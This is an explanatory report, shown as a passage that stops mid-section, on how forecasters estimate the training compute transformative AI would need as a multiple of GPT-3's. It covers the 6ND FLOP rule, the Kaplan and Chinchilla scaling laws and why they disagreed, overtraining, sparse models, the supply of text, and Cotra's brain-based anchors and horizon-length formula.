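# How much more training compute than GPT-3 would transformative AI need?

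## What is being counted: training compute, GPT-3 and transformative AI

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers do to produce an AI model. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Since 2020, forecasters have tried to estimate how much training compute a transformative system would need, often as a multiple of the compute used to train GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in May 2020. Their estimates range from tens of thousands of times GPT-3's compute to more than a hundred thousand trillion times.

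The best-known of these forecasts is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which starts from the computation of the human brain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, made the case for forecasting compute in a 2022 summary of Cotra's report. Many of the methods behind modern AI are decades old and began to outperform other methods only when researchers could run them on far bigger computers. Models also improve fairly regularly as developers add compute, and compute has a standard unit, which data and ideas do not. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, finds Cotra's method the most informative available but concedes that it depends on compute being the bottleneck. Developers also have to hire researchers, run experiments and find some way to give a model a huge number of tries at a task like doing science, and that last part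 may be prohibitively hard. A compute requirement is therefore the amount of compute that training would take if developers managed everything else.

### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication. Forecasters write large totals in scientific notation, so 3e23 means a 3 followed by 23 zeros. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so "+7 OOMs over GPT-3" means ten million times its training compute. A doubling is about 0.3 OOMs. PaLM, a Google model from 2022, took roughly eight times GPT-3's compute according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which puts it at +0.9 OOMs.

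The units are easy to get wrong. FLOP is a total number of operations, while FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. Some papers use the petaflop/s-day, which is 1e15 FLOP per second for a day, or 8.64e19 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, some software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while chip specifications usually count them as two. This choice changes a total by a factor of two. This report counts them as two.

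A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of these operations. The output depends on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. It reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports a dataset in which 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, so a token is about 0.7 of a word. In training, the model predicts each next token, and the training program measures the error and nudges every parameter in the direction that would have reduced it.

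To get the cost, follow one parameter, *w*, while the model processes one token.

- In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the computer multiplies an incoming number *x* by *w* and adds the product to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition: 2 FLOP.
- In the backward pass, which traces the error back through the network, the computer works out how the error depends on *w*, so that it can adjust *w*. This takes another multiplication and another addition: 2 FLOP.
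- The backward pass also has to establish how the error depends on *x*, because *x* came out of an earlier layer whose parameters need adjusting too. That is 2 FLOP more.

The sum is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, training compute C is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* reaches the same rule with whole matrices instead of single parameters. For GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens,

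6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15e23 FLOP.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives 3.14e23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The small gap is due to rounding, since the paper uses the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. The match does not independently confirm the estimate, because the paper's figure comes from the same rule. An independent check would multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed the run achieved. Epoch AI also describes this method, which at least gives a sense of scale. OpenAI used Nvidia V100 chips, with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. At the 25% utilisation that Epoch AI cites for GPT-3, a single V100 would have needed about 320 years for the training run.

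The rule leaves out two small amounts of compute. The first is the final step of changing the parameters, which GPT-3's training program took only once per batch of (at full size) 3.2 million tokens, so it adds negligible compute per token. The second is most of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which the model compares a token with earlier ones in the same passage. For GPT-3, with 96 layers, an internal width of 12,288 and passages of 2,048 tokens, a formula from Kaplan and colleagues shows that this adds about 4.8 billion FLOP to a forward pass of 350 billion, or 1.4%.

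For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N in the rule has to be the number of active parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation* advises this for "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks. Brown and colleagues make a similar adjustment for Google's T5, which uses half its parameters on any given token, by counting 3 FLOP per parameter instead of 6.

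D counts tokens processed, including repeats, because a repeated token takes as much compute as a new one. GPT-3's training run processed its copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times and less than half of its filtered web crawl. C covers only the run that produced the final model, not earlier experiments and failed attempts or later use of the model.

A compute total also does not determine the size of the model. DeepMind trained Gopher with 280 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens, and Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.34 trillion tokens. The rule gives almost the same training compute for both, 5.46e23 and 5.63e23 FLOP, although Gopher is four times as large. Compute-optimal training is the problem of finding the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest prediction error for a given amount of compute.

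### Why forecasters measure from GPT-3

Timing is part of the reason GPT-3 is the baseline. The GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020, and the part of Cotra's report with the compute estimates is dated July 2020. GPT-3 also had ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token, and Brown and colleagues published everything needed for the calculation above.

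GPT-3 was the largest of eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, that OpenAI trained on the same number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that prediction error falls along a smooth power law as compute rises, and the new models followed that curve for two more orders of magnitude with only slight deviations. Abilities improved as error fell. Given a few worked examples in its prompt and no further training, GPT-3 predicted the last word of a passage correctly 86.4% of the time on a test called LAMBADA, where the previous best was 68%. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the write-up of a workshop on GPT-3, reports that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue for much larger models.

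If scale alone had achieved this much, it was sensible to ask how much more would produce a transformative system. The curve can't answer that by itself, because it relates compute to error at predicting text, and nobody knew then or knows now what level of error corresponds to the ability to run a research programme. GPT-3 also did badly on some tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Every estimate of the compute required therefore needs some outside assumption to link the curve to the capability, and forecasters disagree about which assumption to use.

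Some sources, including *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, round GPT-3's training compute down to 1e23 FLOP. The true figure is 3.14e23, about three times that, or half an order of magnitude more. A requirement of 1e30 FLOP is therefore +6.5 OOMs from the true figure but +7 from the rounded one. This hardly matters against a range of 13 OOMs, but two forecasters who seem to differ by half an OOM may have the same estimate in mind.

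### What the trained system is supposed to do

The disagreement about targets is more serious. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) credits Karnofsky with the usual definition of transformative AI: systems that bring about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, in much less time. Cotra asks about a single trained model that would have an impact of that size if people ran many copies of it. Karnofsky's own forecast is for what he calls PASTA, AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Other forecasters use one of the targets in the last three rows below.

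| Target | What the system must do | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Economic transformation | Change the world as much as the industrial revolution did | An outcome, so it also depends on adoption, regulation and physical capital |
| Automation of scientific research | Do the human work that advances science and technology | Some experiments need hands, equipment and waiting time |
| Automation of all cognitive tasks | Match a human professional at every mental task | One stubborn weakness is enough to fail |
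| Automation of remote jobs | Do any job that a person can do through a computer | Leaves out manual work but includes long projects |
| Automation of AI research | Do the work of the people who build AI models | One field, in which computers can test much of the output |

Some of these targets include others. A system that can do every cognitive task can do AI research, so automating all cognitive tasks must take at least as much training compute as automating AI research, and probably takes more. Two people could agree on what each amount of compute makes possible and still publish different requirements because they chose different targets. Economic transformation has no fixed place in this ranking, because it might arrive before full automation if partial automation is profitable enough, or well after it if firms and governments are slow to act.

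Cotra's report suggests how much the compute requirement could depend on what counts as transformative. Her median estimates for a brain-sized neural network run from about 1e31 to about 1e38 FLOP (+7.5 to +14.5 OOMs), depending on how much experience the model must process to get one useful training signal. She thinks models at the low end, which learn from quick feedback, could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable work, such as customer service and routine coding. The high end is relevant if transformation requires abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years. A forecaster who would count an AI that does a good deal of office work as transformative therefore has a reason to look near the bottom of her range, even if they accept the rest of her model.

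The relevant tasks for AI research may lie in between. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a guess by the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, that AI systems would start to improve themselves in earnest once they could handle tasks that take people between a few weeks and a few months. The same retrospective refers to Cotra's forecast throughout as a forecast of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly the all-cognitive-tasks row), although her question was about a transformative model. This kind of substitution is common and makes published numbers look more comparable than they are.

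Differences in definition can explain only some of the variation between estimates. Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same biological quantities under a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. This seems right, because the amount of computation the brain does doesn't depend on the definition a forecaster chooses. Even under a single definition, the range is huge. Cotra told the podcast AXRP (2021) that her model's answer for how much computation a transformative model would take "spans about 22 orders of magnitude". Most of her uncertainty must have other sources, mainly not knowing how compute turns into ability.

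### FLOP needed, FLOP needed later, and the year

People often run three questions together when they argue about these forecasts:

1. How many FLOP would it take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020?
2. How many FLOP would it take with the better algorithms of some later year?
3. In which year could a developer afford that many?

Physical compute is the number of FLOP the chips carry out, and effective compute is that number multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a stated base year. For example, if a training run uses 1e26 physical FLOP and its algorithms need a tenth as much compute as 2020 algorithms for the same result, its effective compute is 1e27 FLOP in 2020 terms.

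Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI would require 1e30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or +6.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) over GPT-3. If algorithms become a hundred times more efficient, developers need only 1e28 physical FLOP, or +4.5 OOMs. Both numbers are correct because they assume different algorithms, but a reader could mistake the difference for a disagreement. Estimating a date also requires knowing what a FLOP will cost and how much developers will spend. Cotra's model includes separate forecasts of both, with spending on a training run capped at 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Epoch AI's summary is slightly confusing because it lists algorithmic progress under affordability, next to chip prices and budgets, although better algorithms change the number of FLOP a developer has to buy and not the price of each.

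Keeping the questions apart matters when judging old forecasts. Cotra's central date for transformative AI was around 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that by 2026 this looked much too late, mainly because her forecast of algorithmic progress was far too slow. If that diagnosis is right, her date can be badly wrong even if her estimate of the FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms is right. That estimate could also be wrong, but the date alone would not show it.

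## How training compute grows with the number of parameters

Forecasters who start from the brain first estimate the model's size, then work out the compute needed to train it. Suppose a forecaster thinks a transformative model needs 3e14 (300 trillion) parameters, a brain-based figure that the next section explains. That is about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has, or +3.2 OOMs. The increase in training compute could be anywhere from +3.2 to more than +7 OOMs, depending on how much data the model processes.

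Training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If D grows as N to the power a, compute grows as N to the power 1 + a. With a = 0, every model trains on the same number of tokens, and compute grows in proportion to model size. With a = 1, tokens grow in proportion to parameters and compute grows as the square of model size, so a model with ten times the parameters needs a hundred times the compute. Researchers usually publish the inverse relation, which gives the best model size for a given compute budget. If that size grows as C to the power p, compute grows as N to the power 1/p, so p = 0.5 is equivalent to a = 1.

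### Kaplan's law: mostly bigger models

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as the model gives more probability to the correct next token. With plenty of data and training time, doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. They also found that the model size with the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, C, grew as C^0.73, while the number of tokens grew only as C^0.27. By this law, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much text.

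This is consistent with their other results, even though those show loss falling slightly faster with more data (an exponent of 0.095) than with more parameters (0.076). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model reaches a lower loss after the same number of tokens, so it needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. On Kaplan's numbers, the efficient approach was to train a very large model and stop long before it had finished improving.

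Under the law, training compute grows as N^1.37, where N is the number of parameters. The 3e14-parameter model has about 3.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more parameters than GPT-3, so it needs about 1.37 × 3.2 ≈ 4.4 OOMs more compute. The number of training tokens rises from GPT-3's 300 billion to only 4.7 trillion.

A second rule in the same paper gives a higher answer. Under this rule, the dataset should grow as N^0.74 to avoid overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training text at the expense of predicting new text. A model eight times as large then needs about five times the data, and compute grows as N^1.74, which gives +5.6 OOMs in the example. If data grows as N^0.8 instead, compute grows as N^1.8, which gives about +5.8 OOMs.

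Kaplan and colleagues noticed that the two rules conflict at large scale. If data grows as slowly as the compute-optimal rule implies, a model eventually has too little text to reach the loss that their compute law predicts. They estimated that this happens at around 1e12 parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days, which is less than three times GPT-3's compute, and warned that either number could be off by an order of magnitude. A model with 3e14 parameters is 300 times larger than that, so the +4.4 estimate extrapolates the law beyond the point where they expected it to fail.

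### Chinchilla: data in step with size

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) gives a very different answer. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways.

1. They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each, and picked out the model with the lowest loss at each amount of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50.
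2. They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6e18 to 3e21 FLOP, and varied the model size within each. Loss was high for models that were too small and for models so large that the budget left them little data, with a clear minimum in between. The minimum moved as C^0.49.
3. They fitted a formula for loss as a function of parameters and tokens to all the results, which gave C^0.46.

All three methods imply that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. The first method gives 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, 205 billion tokens for 10 billion parameters, and 21.2 trillion tokens for 1 trillion parameters. The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from these figures.

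The team tested this result by training two models with 1e21 FLOP each, one of roughly the size Kaplan's law gives (4.74 billion parameters) and one of roughly the size their own law gives (2.80 billion). The smaller model finished with the lower loss. They then trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, a much larger model. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%.

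This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget. It is weaker evidence about the exponent, because Hoffmann and colleagues had only those two comparable runs at large scale. They also saw the curve for the best model size bend downwards at high compute, which suggests that very large models need even more data than their law implies.

### GPT-3 is a low starting point

The exponent describes only how fast compute grows from a starting point, so the compute for a 3e14-parameter model also depends on where we start. GPT-3 is an unusual starting point because it was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. If data grew in exact proportion to parameters from there, compute would grow by 2 × 3.2, or about 6.5 OOMs. The Chinchilla rule requires about twelve times as many tokens per parameter as GPT-3 had, which adds another 1.1 OOMs.

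The full calculation for 20 tokens per parameter is

6 × 3e14 × (20 × 3e14) = 1.1e31 FLOP,

or +7.5 OOMs over GPT-3. The table shows how the answer changes with the rule for data.

| Rule for the 3e14-parameter model's data | Tokens | Training compute | OOMs over GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of tokens as GPT-3 | 0.3 trillion | 5.4e26 FLOP | +3.2 |
| Kaplan's compute-optimal rule, N^0.37 | 4.7 trillion | 8.5e27 FLOP | +4.4 |
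| Kaplan's rule against overfitting, N^0.74 | 74 trillion | 1.3e29 FLOP | +5.6 |
| Data growing as N^0.8 | 116 trillion | 2.1e29 FLOP | +5.8 |
| GPT-3's own ratio, 1.7 tokens per parameter | 514 trillion | 9.3e29 FLOP | +6.5 |
| Chinchilla ratio, 20 tokens per parameter | 6,000 trillion | 1.1e31 FLOP | +7.5 |

The estimate from Kaplan's law also depends on the starting point. The +4.4 in the table applies his exponent to GPT-3's actual training run. His complete formula, which also sets the level of the curve, gives about 1.9e27 FLOP, or +3.8 OOMs. This is lower because GPT-3 processed more tokens than the formula gives for a model of its size.

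Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model of GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters, should be trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens, which takes roughly twelve times the compute that OpenAI used. A forecaster who multiplies GPT-3's compute by the square of the increase in size will therefore get an answer that is about twelve times too low.

### Why the two laws disagreed

The DeepMind team reasonably guessed that Kaplan's learning-rate schedule caused the gap between their results, but two groups tested this in 2024 and both found that it explains little of the gap. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. A training program usually raises it during a short warmup and lowers it toward the end of the run, which helps the model reach a lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used one schedule, long enough for about 131 billion tokens, and measured the loss of shorter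 runs partway through it. The learning rate had barely begun to fall by then, so the loss was worse than in a run planned to stop there.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the difference to Kaplan leaving the embeddings out of the parameter count. The embeddings are the table that turns each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. This table is about half of a model with around 20 million parameters, but a negligible share of one with hundreds of billions. Across the small models Kaplan studied, the count without embeddings therefore grows proportionally faster than the full count, which inflates the exponent.

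*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* uses the loss formula from the Chinchilla paper to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, then analyses them with the embeddings left out. The exponent relating the best model size to training compute was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which constants were used, although the formula implies roughly 0.5. For the same paper, five tiny models were also trained, the largest with 4.6 million parameters. Their results gave an exponent of 0.49 when every parameter was counted and 0.74 when the embeddings were left out.

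Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated Kaplan's experiment at close to its original scale, with more than 900 training runs and models of 5 to 901 million parameters. Copying his set-up on a collection of web text called RefinedWeb, they got an exponent of 0.84, near the 0.88 Kaplan found before adjusting for batch size. They then changed one part of the set-up at a time.

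- When they included the compute of the model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers back into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, the exponent fell to 0.71. Kaplan's formula leaves this layer out, and in the smallest models it accounts for most of the computation.
- Shortening the warmup brought the exponent down to 0.60. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the best total training length for some of the small models. Those models had to process extra tokens just to get past it. This made small models look hungry for data, so the need for data seemed to grow slowly with size.
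- Matching the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run, which was the DeepMind team's explanation, moved the exponent only to 0.57.
- Finally, they chose the learning rate, batch size and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size, and dropped the decay altogether. The exponent was 0.50.

Both studies identify the uncounted computation as a cause, but they differ on how much it explains. Pearce and Song call it the main cause, but they were trying to reproduce Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73 and did not look for a warmup problem. Porian and colleagues used about a thousand times as much compute and reproduced the original 0.88 almost in full, so their longer list of causes is probably the better account. Either way, Kaplan's exponent mostly reflects how small models behave under particular settings, and these effects fade as models grow, so there is little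 reason to use 1.37 for a model with trillions of parameters.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the finding that data should grow in proportion to model size. Porian and colleagues mention that the group behind the MiniCPM model found a higher ratio to be optimal, while researchers at DeepSeek found that cleaner text favours larger models with fewer tokens per parameter. If the best ratio were 10 or 40, the compute in the example would change by 0.3 OOMs, which is small compared with the gap between Kaplan and Chinchilla.

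### The loss formula and its corrected constants

The third of the DeepMind team's methods has been the most useful to forecasters, because it predicts the loss for any combination of size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since even a perfect predictor can't always guess the next word. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens. The sum of the last two terms is the reducible loss.

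The exponents follow from the formula. With a fixed compute budget, more parameters mean fewer tokens, because D = C / (6N). The loss is lowest when a 1% larger model would reduce it as much as 1% more data would, which happens when αA / N^α equals βB / D^β. Solving for N shows that the best model size grows as C to the power β / (α + β). If α and β are equal, that power is 0.5 and data grows in proportion to model size.

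*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the published constants were wrong. It refitted the formula to 240 of the data points, recovered from a figure in the Chinchilla paper by reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
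| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The paper printed β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which overstates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The DeepMind team later confirmed that the fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values. The uncertainty ranges were another sign of a problem, because they were so narrow that the team would have needed some 600,000 training runs to justify them.

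The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicts the ratio DeepMind used. The refit gives about 20, in line with the first two methods. The error grows at larger scales. For 3e14 parameters, the original constants give roughly 320 tokens per parameter and 1.7e32 FLOP, which is 8.7 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3. The refit gives about 12 tokens per parameter and 6.6e30 FLOP, or 7.3 orders of magnitude more. Extrapolating the 2022 paper's formula this far would therefore overestimate the compute by a factor of more than 25.

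The formula also shows that the models in the earlier table differ in quality. With the corrected constants, GPT-3 has a reducible loss of about 0.19, more than two thirds of it from too little data. The 3e14-parameter model trained on Kaplan's 4.7 trillion tokens would reach 0.053, almost all of it again from too little data. That training run would take 8.5e27 FLOP, and the same compute would get a model with only 10 trillion parameters to about 0.028. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 3e14-parameter model would reach 0.008. So the +4.4 and +7.5 orders of magnitude are the training compute for two models of the same size but very different quality. A forecaster who thinks a brain-sized network would be transformative has to specify how thoroughly it would be trained.

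It is unclear how far to trust these estimates at 3e14 parameters, which is more than 4,000 times the size of Chinchilla. The statistical error is fairly small, since shifting the refitted exponent by one standard error moves the answer by about a quarter of an OOM. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) deliberately distorted the inputs to the original analysis and found that its guidance held up. The shape of the formula is a bigger worry. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a new law that combines features of Kaplan's and Chinchilla's. When fitted to a full set of training runs, the two did about equally well at the farthest extrapolations, with errors of 2.46 for the Chinchilla form and 2.32 for the new one. When fitted to only an L-shaped selection of runs, their errors were 9.82 and 1.57. Even then, the Chinchilla form explained over 95% of the variation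 in the observed runs, so a close fit does not guarantee accurate predictions far outside them.

### Training small models for longer

All of these laws describe how to get the lowest loss from a given amount of training compute. A company that will run a model for millions of users also needs compute for every token the finished model reads or writes, about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Training a smaller model for longer than the compute-optimal length, which researchers call overtraining, can therefore use less compute overall. Porian and colleagues cite work by Sardana and Frankle showing that the best model size shrinks once a developer counts the compute expected for running the model.

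Under the corrected loss formula, a model with 35 billion parameters trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens can reach the same loss as a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Training the smaller model takes around 30% more compute, but each later use takes half as much. A model with 17.5 billion parameters would need 29 trillion tokens and five times the training compute to reach that loss, and below about 11 billion parameters no amount of data is enough.

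Developers have gone a long way in this direction, as shown by the published sizes and token counts of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from Meta, DeepSeek and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The compute figures below use the 6ND rule with active parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute | OOMs over GPT-3 |
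|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.15e23 FLOP | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2e23 FLOP | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8e25 FLOP | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3e24 FLOP | +1.0 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 3.0e24 FLOP | +1.0 |

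Meta's 8-billion-parameter model is less than a twentieth of GPT-3's size but took more than twice as much compute to train. Llama 3.1 405B is a fairer test of the exponents because it is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters on every token. It has 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3. For a model of that size, Kaplan's exponent would predict 0.5 orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-3, and the 20-token rule would predict 1.8. The actual increase was 2.1 orders of magnitude.

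### Sparse models

Kimi K2 has more than twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but Moonshot AI trained it with less than a tenth of the compute. Like DeepSeek-V3, it is a mixture-of-experts model with relatively few active parameters.

When the Chinchilla paper came out, it was unclear whether sparse models would be worthwhile at large scale. Hoffmann and colleagues cite an analysis by Clark and colleagues in which the benefit of adding experts shrank as models grew, but note that it kept the number of training tokens fixed, as Kaplan's had, and so may have underestimated the benefit. Several leading open-weight developers have since adopted sparse models.

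If the model in the 3e14-parameter example is sparse, the estimate of its training compute depends on which parameters the forecaster counts. DeepSeek-V3 uses about one parameter in 18 for each token. At that sparsity, a model with 3e14 total parameters would have about 1.7e13 active ones. It would need 3.3e28 FLOP (+5.0 OOMs) at 20 tokens per active parameter, or 6e29 FLOP (+6.3 OOMs) at 20 tokens per stored parameter. The Chinchilla experiments can't show which ratio is right, because they used dense models. An analogy with the brain can't either, unless the forecaster decides whether parameters stand for the brain's storage or for the work it does each second.

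### The supply of text

At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3e14 parameters would need 6 quadrillion training tokens, and people have probably not written that much usable text. Chinchilla's dataset held a little over 2 trillion tokens, judging by how often the training run went through each part of it, so the model would need over 2,000 such datasets. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world's public human-written text, adjusted for quality, comes to about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The model would need six times the top of that range.

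Developers can reuse text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over the same text help nearly as much as the same amount of new text, and that further passes add less and less. Four passes over 300 trillion tokens would give a 3e14-parameter model 4 tokens per parameter, and training would take 2.2e30 FLOP, or +6.8 OOMs. A shortage of text therefore reduces the compute needed to train a model of this size, but it also makes the model worse. With the same compute and enough text, a developer would train a smaller model on more data.

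Images, video, text written by other models and practice through reinforcement learning could all add to the supply of training data. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter may not apply to them, because it comes from runs that mostly made less than one pass through human-written text, and a token that a model generates for itself may teach it much more or much less than one from a book.

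## From the human brain to a training budget: model size and horizon length

The 3e14 parameters in the examples above come from an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. Joe Carlsmith produced it for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Cotra also worked. Cotra converted it into a model size, then estimated how much experience a model of that size would need in training. Three of the six estimates in her 2020 report use this method, and together they account for about two thirds of the weight in her forecast.

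### How much computation the brain does

Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as the human brain, assuming it had the right software. This is a looser question than how many operations the brain performs, since the brain may do nothing that resembles a FLOP. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the number.

Carlsmith trusted the mechanistic method most. It counts the electrical pulses that neurons send each other across junctions called synapses. The human brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, and a pulse crosses each one roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, so there are about 1e13 to 1e15 crossings per second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each crossing, the total is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith found this range plausible. The count leaves out other kinds of signaling,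 such as chemicals that diffuse between cells and electric fields that affect neighbouring neurons. Including these could raise the estimate, but he thought the arguments for a lower number were stronger.

The functional method estimates the compute a machine would need to do the job of one part of the brain that machines can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales that estimate up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this method less weight because nobody is sure of everything the visual cortex does, and the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain.

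The limit method uses the brain's energy budget to bound its computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3e-21 joules at body temperature. A brain runs on around 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7e21 bits per second. If the brain has to erase at least one bit for each FLOP's worth of useful work, then 7e21 is also a ceiling on the FLOP/s required. Carlsmith didn't consider the argument conclusive, but he gave a less than 10% chance that the requirement is above 1e21 FLOP/s. He mentioned the fourth method, based on how much information the brain's parts can send each other, mainly to encourage further work.

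Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, thought 1e15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, though he warned that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low numbers. Even so, his estimate implies that speed was not the obstacle in 2020. About ten of the V100 chips that OpenAI used for GPT-3 can do 1e15 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith gives their price as roughly $10,000 each. But nobody had the software. Machine learning developers produce it by training, which means running the system a great many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about 5 million games of Go.

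### From brain speed to 3e14 parameters

Cotra assumed that the neural networks of 2020 were less well designed than the brain, so a transformative model would need about ten times as much computation to do the same work. This raises the estimate from 1e15 to 1e16. The factor of ten is a judgement, and she gives it a wide range in her forecasting model.

The unit also changes, from FLOP per second to FLOP per subjective second, because a model can run faster or slower than a person. In Epoch AI's example, people read three to four words a second, so a subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three to four words, or roughly five tokens. A model that does a thousand times as many FLOP/s as the brain, but also reads a thousand times as fast, does the same number of FLOP per subjective second as the brain.

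To get from there to parameters, Cotra needed to know how many operations a network does with each parameter in a subjective second. She multiplied two ranges:

- Typical networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input.
- A transformative model would probably need to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per subjective second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and react to events in 100 to 250 milliseconds, and both figures fall inside this range. So does the rate at which pulses cross a synapse, if a parameter is something like a synapse.

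The product is 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, so a model running at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second could have from 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. Cotra expected researchers to aim for fewer parameters, since smaller models need less data, and chose a ratio of about 30. Dividing 1e16 by 30 gives 3e14 parameters, a little below the number of synapses in the brain under her assumptions.

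GPT-3 does about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. At five tokens per subjective second, that is 10 FLOP per parameter, or 1.75e12 FLOP in total, every subjective second. Cotra's transformative model does nearly 6,000 times as much. With GPT-3's ratio of compute to parameters, it would have 1e15 parameters instead of 3e14, a small difference compared with the width of her range.

### The training formula

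The next step is to estimate the training compute for such a model. Cotra's formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^a.

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^a is the number of data points needed to train it. She set a at about 0.8, based largely on the 2020 scaling laws. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience per data point.

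The effective horizon length is the average amount of data a model has to process before it is possible to determine, with a given level of confidence, whether a small change made during training improved or worsened the model. In next-word prediction, the horizon is about one token, or a fifth of a subjective second. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an analysis by a researcher at Epoch AI, contrasts balancing a pole on your hand, where feedback takes less than a second, with running a company, where it can take years. Those two horizons could differ by a factor of 100 million.

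Compute is proportional to H in the formula because the model has to run for the whole of each data point. For example, if someone inserted a blank frame after every real frame in a video game, a model learning to play it would have just as much to learn, but each data point would take twice as long, so training should take about twice the compute.

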